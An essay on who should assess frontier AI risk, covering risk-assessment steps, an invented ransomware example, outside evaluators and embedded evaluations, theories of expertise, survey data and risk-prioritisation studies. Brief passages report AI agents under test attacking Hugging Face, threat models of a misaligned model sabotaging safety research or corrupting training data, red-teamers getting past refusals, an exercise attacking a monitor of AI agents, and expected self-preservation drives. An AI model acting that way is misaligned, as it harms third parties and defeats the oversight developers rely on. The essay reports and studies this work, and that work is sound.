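# Who should assess AI risk: developers, academic researchers, policy analysts and the public

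## What an AI risk assessment contains and who produces it

An AI risk assessment is a judgement about what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is, and whether people should tolerate it. Most of the attention goes to large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants. A handful of companies train these models at great expense, test them in-house before release, and publish part of what they find. Since 2022 a few outside organisations have also run tests, and some governments now do too.

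Who should assess AI risk is an open question. A developer (a company that trains an AI model, together with the researchers it employs) knows its model far better than an outsider can, but it loses sales and time if the assessment goes badly. Outsiders can object more freely, but they have often barely seen the model. Much of the work also has little to do with computer science. For example, assessors have to guess how criminals behave and decide how much danger is acceptable for other people.

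### The tasks, in order

The closest thing to an official procedure is the European Union's voluntary code for companies that sell the most capable models there. Each company that signs the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) agrees to identify a model's serious risks, analyse each one, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the company adds protections and repeats the process. It must complete the process at least once before the model reaches the European market.

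"Analyse" hides most of the labour. Unpacked, and with an outside check added, the job comes to six tasks:

1. Choose the harms that will get time and money.
2. Write a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how the system could lead to a particular harm.
3. Test what the system can do, and test the safeguards that are supposed to stop it.
4. Estimate how likely the harm is.
5. Have somebody else check the argument.
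6. Decide whether the risk is acceptable.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a report from Oxford, divides the process differently, into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. It also sorts the unsolved problems by cause. Some exist because scientists disagree, some because AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and some because everyone agrees on what to do but it still doesn't happen. More expertise will not help much with the last group.

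### An invented example

Suppose a company is about to release a model that writes software well. Its staff think the model might help criminals break into computers, give bad medical advice, or make lonely teenagers lonelier. They have six weeks to assess it, so they test only for the first risk. The assessment won't cover the other two, however good its tests are.

The next part of the assessment is the threat model, in which an amateur wants to lock up a hospital's files and demand money. The amateur has to find a weak login, write or obtain a program that locks files, spread it through the hospital's network before anyone notices, and collect the ransom. The staff, who are programmers, assume the AI model would help most with writing the program. A hospital technician tells them that criminals already sell such programs and that amateurs get stuck on spreading them, so the staff change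 what they test.

The testers build ten practice networks, switch off the model's refusals, and give it tools and several attempts at each network. It takes over three. This effort to bring out the model's full abilities is called elicitation. The testers then switch the refusals back on and pay people to get around them, and about half succeed.

Suppose 2,000 amateurs a year try this and, without help, 1 in 500 succeeds, so four hospitals are successfully attacked. The staff estimate that the model would raise the success rate to 1 in 200. If the safeguards turn away half of the amateurs, 1,000 people still succeed at the old rate and 1,000 at the new one. That gives two hospitals plus five, or seven a year, three more than before. This result depends on the 1 in 200 figure, which no test produced. The staff judged it from success on three of ten practice networks and their sense of how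 practice networks differ from real ones.

An outside reviewer then notices that nobody was defending the practice networks, so the real number might be lower, and that the testers had only six weeks, while criminals will have a year, so it might be higher. The reviewer also asks where the 2,000 came from.

The last step is to decide whether cheaper software justifies harm to three more hospitals a year. Some companies would consider the model's marginal risk, which is how much risk it adds beyond that of products already on sale. If a rival sells an equally good model, the marginal risk may be close to zero, but the hospitals are no safer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the research, there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases the model.

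### The people involved

Developers have the facts that matter most, including how they trained the model, what it does inside the company before customers use it, and which worries their own staff have raised. They also have the most obvious stake in the outcome. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that these firms compete on capability, speed and market position while they decide when their own product is too risky to release. The paper also mentions groupthink, in which people in a close team stop voicing doubts.

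Academic researchers bring research methods and specialist knowledge of fields such as biology or law. They want results they can publish, and they often need a developer's permission to study the systems that interest them.

Policy analysts work in government, think tanks and advocacy bodies, and study the rules and institutions around AI. They know what happened when other industries assessed their own risks. Their stake in the results is easier to miss. Many work for organisations that already have a position on regulation, which a risk estimate can strengthen or weaken.

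Independent evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test AI systems or review claims about them. METR and Apollo Research are among the best known. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR in September 2026 that there are only a few dozen worldwide (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). These evaluators know how to get a model to show its full ability, and they depend on developers for continued access.

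Governments also run testing bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. These bodies answer to governments that may also want their AI industries to grow.

The public bears most of the harm from AI and has the least say. People who use a system, or who live with its effects, see things that no test covers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify harms from technology. Reporting a harm to someone who can act on it is harder. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products and found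 that only three accept anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they talked to did not know the reporting options, so members of the public are unlikely to know them.

### First, second and third parties

Bommasani and colleagues sort assessments by the assessor's relationship to the developer. The developer does first-party assessments, its contractors do second-party assessments, and people with no commercial or contractual entanglement with it do third-party assessments. In the hospital example, the company's own staff are the first party, the people it pays to get round the refusals are second parties, and a university group that buys an ordinary subscription after release and gets round them is a third party.

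The California Report on Frontier AI Policy lists three strengths of third parties: there are thousands of them, they are more varied than a developer's staff, and they are independent. This is persuasive for third parties as a whole, but less so for the organisations that most people now mean by "third-party evaluator", which are small, draw on a narrow pool of specialists, and often work under an agreement with the developer. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, use "third-party" for auditors who would see a company's confidential records under strict terms. Someone who commissions or reads an assessment therefore learns little from the label, and would do better to ask who chose the questions and who could have stopped publication.

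### Producing facts and judging them

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, made another distinction between fact generation and evidence analysis. Fact generation means producing new evidence, for example by running a test, and evidence analysis means judging what existing evidence shows overall. The UK institute generates facts when it measures whether a model has a dangerous ability, as does a security firm when it tries, with permission, to break into a developer's servers. METR mostly analyses evidence when it reviews a risk report (a developer's published argument about how much risk its systems pose).

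Shlegeris finds it odd that well-known papers on AI auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat the two as one job. The skills seem very different to him, and he sees no particular reason why the people who attack the servers should work for the same organization as the people who write the overall verdict. He also suspects that when the risks become serious, outsiders will produce only a small part of the relevant facts, and the company will report the rest.

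If that last guess is right, an outside assessor's main job is to reason well about evidence from someone with a stake in the answer, and a person can be good at that without ever having trained a model. But the two kinds of work overlap. A reviewer who has never run a test on a practice network may not think to ask whether anyone was defending it. Organisations also do some of each, and Shlegeris lists one METR report under both headings. METR records that one of its employees and one of Redwood's spent three weeks in 2026 attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, which is clearly fact generation.

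### Two kinds of training

"Training in governance" and "training in epistemology" sound like degrees. For this purpose they are closer to habits.

Governance is the set of rules, institutions and incentives by which people oversee a technology. Someone trained in it asks who has the power to delay the invented company's release, whether that person's bonus depends on the release date, what the company has promised to do after a bad result, and who would notice if it did nothing.

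Epistemology is the study of what justifies a belief. In practice, it involves sound inference, decent survey design and honesty about uncertainty. Someone with this training would have reported the 1 in 200 as a range and said it was a guess. They would have asked several hospital technicians, without leading questions. They would have written "we looked for six weeks and found nothing" instead of "safe". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that when red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) finds no risks, the risks may still be high, particularly if the red team had little access or money.

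Many people who build AI systems were educated in mathematics and programming and have never had either kind of training. Brundage and colleagues list developers' limited ability to anticipate the external risks of their own systems as a weakness separate from their financial interests. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University goes further and argues that much of the expertise needed to prevent harm lies outside the companies.

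Many people with the relevant training have never built an AI system. They may take a low test score as proof that a model lacks an ability when the testers only prompted it poorly, or trust a benchmark because of its name. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) includes regulators in this group because they can order an evaluation but rarely know how to design one.

So there are two simple answers to the question of who should assess AI risk, and each has respectable backers.

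One view is that the people who know a system best should assess its risks. This is roughly how the industry works now. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from a body whose members are the large developers, describes internal teams that assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then the protections against them, and that bring in outsiders "where appropriate" to confirm and supplement their work. The argument for this is that some of the evidence would help criminals if it got out, and that an outsider with ten days of access will get things wrong.

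The alternative is to have people with nothing to gain assess the risk. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* compares AI companies to firms that cannot audit their own accounts and drug makers that cannot approve their own drugs. But suitable assessors are hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that assessors need expertise, so their careers have probably crossed with those of the people they assess. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "trust but verify", which is sensible but leaves open who should do the verifying.

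### A short history

At first, developers tested their own models. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, after three years as a researcher there, because she thought a neutral organisation should build the tests and expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside. TIME reported in March 2024 that she started alone. Her project, ARC Evals, was named after its parent, the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in December 2023.

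METR first tested whether a model could copy itself across the internet and earn money to pay for its own computers. Barnes said METR chose this because she worried about systems that nobody could switch off, and because such tests needed less specialist knowledge than tests about biological weapons. The testers' expertise therefore influenced which danger they tested for.

Governments became involved in late 2023. In October, President Biden issued an executive order telling companies to share safety test results. In November, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration in Britain that gave safety testing a central place. But METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME, "The evals are not ready." In 2025, the EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and METR began to review developers' written arguments about risk as well as testing their models.

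The arrangement came under strain in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The same month, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as embedded evaluators. METR joined them there in October. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations for its own pilot. Researchers immediately complained that the access fell well short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

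One of the four was Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo said it would send six people for four months. By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) gives both versions. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was withholding promised access and had reduced the assessment to part of one model's training. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the offer. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with its transcripts and monitors, and could ask for more.

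Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so readers cannot tell how large the gap is. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, describes independent evaluation as dependent on the goodwill of a few very valuable companies, and nothing in the quarrel contradicts that. Nightingale, a small AI safety group, expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

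## Choosing people who count as experts

The hospital technician in the invented example has no training in AI, but one remark from the technician changed what the company tested. Whoever commissions a risk assessment needs a way to identify such people in advance, and to recognize when a distinguished scientist has nothing to add on the point at hand. Sociologists, philosophers and psychologists have all worked on this problem, mostly without AI in mind.

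### Doing the work and talking about it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) base their theory of expertise on their own work as sociologists. A sociologist studying a group of physicists starts with no expertise. After enough time among them, the sociologist gains interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation about the physics and analyse how the group works. Contributory expertise is enough to add something to the physics itself, and sociologists rarely reach it.

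The case Collins and Evans return to most is that of the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in northern England. After radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills there, government scientists had to decide what to do about the flocks. The farmers knew how sheep live on those hills and how rainwater moves across them, and they had farmed near a nuclear plant for decades, but the scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans think the case shows only that the farmers were a second small group of specialists, who happened to have no certificates. Many other people use it to show that the public has expertise.

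In this theory, only one side, either the scientists or the farmers, needs interactional expertise in the other's field. That side is then responsible for combining the two bodies of knowledge. If neither side has it, a go-between has to translate. AIDS activists in San Francisco took on this work themselves by learning the language of medical research, and researchers then let them into the discussion of clinical trials.

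A developer's staff are in the same position as the government scientists. They can't expect a hospital technician to learn about neural networks, so they have to learn enough about hospitals to ask good questions. Judging a risk report mostly takes interactional expertise in machine learning, while running a good capability evaluation (a test of what a system can do) takes contributory expertise.

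Collins and Evans group scientists who comment outside their specialism with the general public, because these scientists know distant fields only through simplified accounts. The two make a partial exception for managers of large scientific projects, who have done research in a related field and so know what a contribution involves. Such experience might suit the head of an assessment team.

Having a stake in a risk is different from having expertise about it. If London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers, the financiers would have owned the sheep and had a right to a say, but the farmers would still have had all the knowledge. People who live with an AI system's effects have a claim to be heard on what risk is acceptable, even if they know nothing technical. Some of them also know things the assessors need to know, which is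 a separate reason to ask them.

The theory sometimes recommends less public involvement. In 1984 Britain's electricity board staged a televised crash between a train and a flask of the type it used to carry spent nuclear fuel, and the flask survived. The board's chairman said that anyone still unconvinced would never be convinced. Other specialists noticed that the board had removed the wagon's wheels, which could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse. Viewers had no way to know that this mattered, and people watching a video of a chatbot refusing to help a criminal are similarly unable to judge the test.

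### Harms that have not happened yet

Long experience doesn't always produce skill. Kahneman and Klein, who had spent their careers on opposite sides of this question, compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied fire commanders, who often think of only one plan and are usually right. Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but when his assessments were checked against figures from the training school, they had almost no predictive value.

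Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. Their paper, "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", concludes that a person's intuition deserves trust if the situation offers reliable cues and the person has had a proper chance to learn them. Nurses who look after sick newborns meet both conditions. Stock pickers don't, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Long-range political forecasters don't either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed such experts for years and found them no better than people who read newspapers. An expert's confidence is a poor guide, since flimsy but consistent evidence also makes people confident.

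People can learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true. A safety team could make a similar but milder mistake if it judges a model safe, the company releases it, and nobody reports any harm. Criminals don't announce which model they used, so the team would hear nothing even if the model had helped them, and it would grow more confident with each release.

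By these tests, several people are experts on parts of the hospital attack. Someone who breaks into networks for a living soon learns whether a guess was right, and so does an engineer trying to get more out of a model in a test. The technician has seen where attackers get stuck. Nobody has had comparable practice at estimating how much a new model will raise the number of successful attacks in a year, let alone the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. Kahneman and Klein call such patchy skill "fractionated expertise" and believe it is normal in most professions.

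They were writing about intuition, though. A threat model that sets out its steps and numbers can be worth reading even if its author's intuition is worthless, because other people can check the steps.

Collins and Evans reach a similar conclusion by another route. They distinguish sciences that can settle a dispute in the laboratory from "historical" sciences, which deal with one-off trends and may never settle it. Their example is global warming, where people's decisions also change the outcome. Future harm from AI seems to be the same kind of problem, since the number of hospitals criminals attack will depend on what hospitals fix, what governments forbid and what developers sell. For such questions, Collins and Evans want experts on politics and policy to take part in the technical discussion itself, and they want the public to have a say too. A policy analyst who knows how slowly hospitals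 act on security warnings therefore contributes to the risk estimate.

### When the experts disagree

The person who commissions the assessment will usually be a novice in most of these fields, and the experts will contradict each other. The novice can either judge the experts or study the issue and settle it personally. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a critique of work on this subject, calls the second option extremely unpromising because the experts' training gives them too large an advantage. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to judge experts, though some work better than others for AI risk.

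Even a novice who can't follow the technical points may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other never does. Goldman counts this as a modest sign of greater expertise but warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice at debating. Public argument about AI rewards that kind of practice, so written exchanges are probably better evidence.

Counting how many experts take each side is riskier. Suppose an expert would accept a certain claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Hearing that this expert accepts it multiplies the odds in its favour by four. If the odds began as even, the claim is now 80% likely. A second expert, just as good and fully independent, multiplies the odds by four again, which makes the claim about 94% likely. In general, the second opinion multiplies the odds by

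$$\frac{P(\text{second accepts} \mid \text{first accepts, claim true})}{P(\text{second accepts} \mid \text{first accepts, claim false})}$$

If the second expert copies the first, both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. An expert who copies only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but argues that the formal argument against it depends on an illegitimate assumption and that its principle is not true in general. This has some merit, since a careful person's choice of whom to follow is some evidence about the leader. For AI risk, the practical question is where people got their opinions. Ten safety researchers who read the same essays and attended the same fellowship count as fewer than ten independent opinions,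 and so do ten engineers from one company.

Credentials have a similar problem. Goldman treats them as agreement by other experts, so a doctorate in machine learning shows that specialists approve of someone's work in that field, but not how well that person understands criminals.

Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Whole fields can also be biased if their funding depends on making their evidence sound strong. In AI, developers' staff are the obvious people to suspect of bias, but a career in AI safety is also easier to fund if the danger is large.

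Goldman thinks track records might be the best evidence of expertise. Most people today can't assess an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in 2130, but anyone in the right place on the day can check it. Predictions about what AI models will be able to do next year can be checked in the same way, and later sections of an assessment can draw on people's measured forecasting accuracy. Track records are less useful for predictions of catastrophe, because someone who predicts every January that there will be no AI catastrophe that year will have a perfect record until one happens.

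### Trespassing

After winning two Nobel Prizes, the chemist Linus Pauling claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested this and found no such effect. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) uses the case to define a trespasser as someone competent in one field who judges questions in another without the evidence or skills it requires.

Pauling is an easy case because cancer treatment plainly belongs to medicine. Ballantyne is more worried about "hybridized" questions, which take evidence or skills from several fields to answer. "How dangerous is this model?" is one such question, and almost anyone who answers it alone and with confidence is trespassing. Ballantyne objects to people holding firm opinions in other fields, not to their looking into them. A person who notices they hold such an opinion should either learn the other field or become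 less confident.

Trespassers, who judge questions outside their own field, have three possible excuses: the other field has nothing relevant to offer, their own evidence already settles the matter, or their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks each excuse is sometimes sound but people rarely have good reason to rely on any of them.

Machine-learning researchers tend to dismiss AI safety as an empty field, and some regard theories about the goals of future AI systems as science fiction they don't need to study. Ballantyne accepts emptiness as a reason to dismiss astrology, but a LessWrong post, *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, objects that anyone who already believes a field is empty can use this reason. Collins and Evans say that we must choose which fields count before we choose experts within them, but admit they have almost nothing to offer on how to choose the fields.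 Much of the disagreement over AI risk is about that choice. It gets easier when a field makes claims that others can test, as AI safety increasingly does in work like Apollo Research's.

Philosophers usually rely on the third excuse, that their skills carry over to other fields, because they are trained in careful argument and every field contains careless argument. Ballantyne considers evidence from psychology. In a 1941 repeat of a 1908 experiment, boys shot a BB gun at an underwater target, and those who had first heard how water bends light adjusted faster when the target moved to a new depth. Skills can carry over, then, but in this case the new task was almost the same as the old one. Moving from ideal rational agents to neural networks trained on text is a much bigger change. Even a philosopher whose skills carried over would lack evidence about how such networks behave, and Ballantyne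 notes that people whose skills fail to transfer often believe they have succeeded.

Policy analysts go beyond their expertise when they expect AI to develop as the industries they have studied did. Those industries may be a good guide to how companies behave under commercial pressure, but they don't help in interpreting an AI system's low test score.

So the criticism that they speak outside their field applies to all of them, and to safety researchers who make confident claims about biology or war. This probably does the most harm when machine-learning researchers do it, because listeners are less likely to notice that the question is no longer about machine learning.

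Ballantyne points out that experts can stay inside their own field by making conditional claims. A programmer can say, "If amateurs mostly get stuck on spreading the program, this model will not help them much," and leave the first half to someone who knows. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more forgiving of experts who trespass on other fields. They think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit, but that a justified trespasser must also know whom to defer to and take those people's opinions very seriously. To check for this, an interviewer could reasonably ask any candidate which specialists have changed the candidate's mind, and about what.

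### What AI researchers know about AI safety

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides some survey evidence on how far expertise in AI extends to its risks. Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety, and 111 of them (about 10%) answered. Most of the people emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Of the respondents, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

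Survey respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. About 63% had at most heard of it. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Everyone knew something about machine-learning algorithms. The safety researchers knew the safety ideas better than the other respondents did, but were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning ideas, especially the harder ones.

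Field's abstract states that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. That can't be right, because if 63% had at most heard of it, the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The 21% are those who said they knew it well or fairly well.

Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists. These are the average ratings for seven of the statements in Field's survey:

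| Statement | Everyone | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.98 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 2.54 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
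| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.17 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Field finds two outlooks in the answers. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks are overstated, that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can switch them off. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected drives for self-preservation and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. Each outlook is a set of answers that tend to go together, and many respondents will fit neither neatly. The groups also differ less than the labels suggest, since they nearly agree about self-preservation and industry respondents most firmly rejected the idea that safety work wastes time.

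The people who knew least about AI safety were the least worried, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (Ballantyne and Dunning, 2018) describes a similar pattern for science in general, where the people most dismissive of scientists lacked basic knowledge of scientific method.

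But the causation could easily run the other way, since people who are worried about AI go and read about it. Some of the correlations are also weak. The one between knowing the concept of instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field also gave each person a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article for comparison, and opinions hardly moved. This result doesn't support the suggestion, but it doesn't refute it either, because a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing a field.

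The choice of terms also matters. Field took the safety ideas from reviews of the safety literature, so the test partly measures how much time people have spent among those who use these terms. Astrologers would do well on a test of astrological terms, and few of them would call astrology overrated. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. About half the sample expected self-preservation drives, far more than knew the term "instrumental convergence" well. And 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, though most of them had presumably trained a model to make as few errors as possible on its examples, which is what the term means.

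The safety group had only about ten people (9 per cent of 111), most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Its averages probably come from just seven people, because each one is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11 divided by 7). If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1, the average would have risen by 0.57. Field adds that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, and that expert opinion can shift quickly after a breakthrough, so the figures on AGI are probably out of date.

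### Who is on the panel

Even rough figures like these show how much a panel's verdict can depend on its membership. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, the whole sample averaged 3.13, slightly on the side of yes. A panel with equal numbers of safety researchers and academics who answered like those in the survey would average (1.57 + 3.27) / 2 = 2.42, clearly on the side of no, without anyone having changed their mind. If one of the seven safety researchers had answered 5 instead of 1, the panel's average would be about 2.7, still on the side of no.

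Replacing one academic with a second safety researcher on a panel of twelve moves its average past the midpoint, from 3.13 with eleven academics to 2.99 with ten.

No mix of professions on an expert panel is obviously correct. Allocating seats in proportion to the size of each profession would give most of them to people who have never studied AI risk. Choosing people who have studied it favours those who thought it worth studying, who are mostly worried about it. People who set up Delphi studies, in which a panel answers questions in several rounds, or government advisory panels have to make the same choice.

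It helps to ask narrower questions. Whether catastrophic risks are overstated is a hybrid question on which nobody has had feedback, so the average answer mostly reflects who was invited to respond. People who attack and defend networks are the right ones to ask whether a model can spread through a defended network, and their views on AI in general matter much less.

When a panel does have to answer the broad question, it should report each group's average separately. A panel split equally between academics and industry staff would have averaged 3.42 on the same statement where the other panel averaged 2.42, and both could accurately be called panels of AI experts.

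## Choosing which harms to assess

A hypothetical company might test its model for hacking but drop its concerns about medical advice and lonely teenagers. Reviewers could find faults in the hacking tests, but they would have no tests or estimates to examine for the dropped concerns. They could check every number in the assessment and never learn that the model gives dangerous advice about insulin.

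Assessors tend to pick harms that they were trained to notice and that they know how to measure. This is one reason two lists from 2026 differ sharply. A developer drew up one, and 272 experts rated the other.

### Three threat models

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report built around three threat models.

One possible harm comes from misalignment in high-stakes settings. A misaligned model acts in ways that a reasonable person who understood the situation would object to. In this case, the developer relies on the model for its own work and gives it access to sensitive systems, and the model abuses that position, for example by tampering with safety research or corrupting the data used to train its successors.

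Automated AI research is another possible source of harm. Anthropic watches for models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. Power could then shift between countries, or away from humans, before anyone could respond.

The remaining threat model is chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the rulebook behind the report, splits it into known and new weapons. A model might help someone with an undergraduate science degree make known weapons, or take the place of one of a few hundred leading specialists in developing new ones. Some readers therefore count four threat models.

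In that policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic" only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence and the destabilization of global systems. Three more hospitals a year would not qualify. The company says it also cares about other risks and handles them through its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society. It also publishes cases of misuse, and its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers seven areas, including scams, surveillance and influence operations. Readers can't work out from these cases how much misuse the company failed to detect.

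The most disputed omission is cyberattacks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Hacking therefore changed a rating in the report, even though the report has no separate threat model for it. Meanwhile, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls the omission odd in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He understands the argument that a cyberattack isn't catastrophic enough by itself, but thinks that in practice a developer has to deal with it.

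The misalignment threat model is also narrow because it covers only harm that a model does on purpose, which leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. Mowshowitz points to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. The attack was arguably deliberate, but most of the damage around it was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process.

Anthropic lists eight pathways by which misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and considers the risk from any others low, largely because it tried hard to think of more. Mowshowitz objects that dealing with eight dangers a developer thought of itself is little evidence that it is safe from one it missed. The evidence would be stronger if someone else had chosen the eight after the safeguards were in place, because the safeguards could not have been designed around them.

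The short list is defensible. Covering three threat models took 186 pages, or 62 each, and covering 24 risks at that rate would take almost 1,500. Only a developer can study what its unreleased models do, whereas economists can study job losses without its help. This division of labour makes sense if other people do assess the remaining harms and the developer says plainly which ones it has left to them.

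### Twenty-four risks

The longer list comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. The study took its 24 risks from a database that condenses 1,725 entries from 74 earlier frameworks. After each round, the experts saw how the others had answered and why, without names, and could change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

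For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, then assuming that they take sensible, affordable precautions. If nothing changed, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With precautions, only five risks had a chance that high, though none had less than a 5% chance.

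These are the five risks with the highest average severity, with a comparison to Anthropic's report:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with precautions | In Anthropic's three threat models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | Partly |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | Chemical and biological weapons only |
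| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | Partly, under automated research |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% | No |

The order means little, since only 0.05 points separate the top from the bottom. The gaps in the last column matter more. Competition between developers scores as high as the most severe risks, and Anthropic is one of the competitors. Its policy cites competition as a reason it can't promise to follow its own safety recommendations for the industry unless rivals do too, but nobody at the company has to estimate how much harm competition will do.

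The definitions explain part of the difference. The top level of the Delphi scale includes both a $100 billion loss and the end of humanity, so some outcomes the experts counted as catastrophes would be too small for Anthropic's report.

The panel's make-up also matters. Of the 227 experts who gave an employer, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations, 30 at other companies, 20 at other organisations, 12 in government and 9 at frontier AI companies (those that build the most advanced models). The experts lived in 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. The researchers could trace 826 invitations, which 163 people accepted. Other experts came through professional contacts or nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues concede that volunteers may worry more than their peers.

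To join the panel, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance, so the hospital technician would not have qualified. The panel judged that users and the affected public are the most vulnerable to AI risks, and that developers and governments are the most responsible for addressing them. Frontier companies and governments had 21 seats between them, but no one sat on the panel to represent users or the affected public.

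Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Thirty-four said they knew about environmental harm and 163 about the opacity of AI systems, so each rating reflects the views of specialists in that risk. This probably raises all the ratings, and it means that comparing two risks is partly comparing the two groups of experts who rated them.

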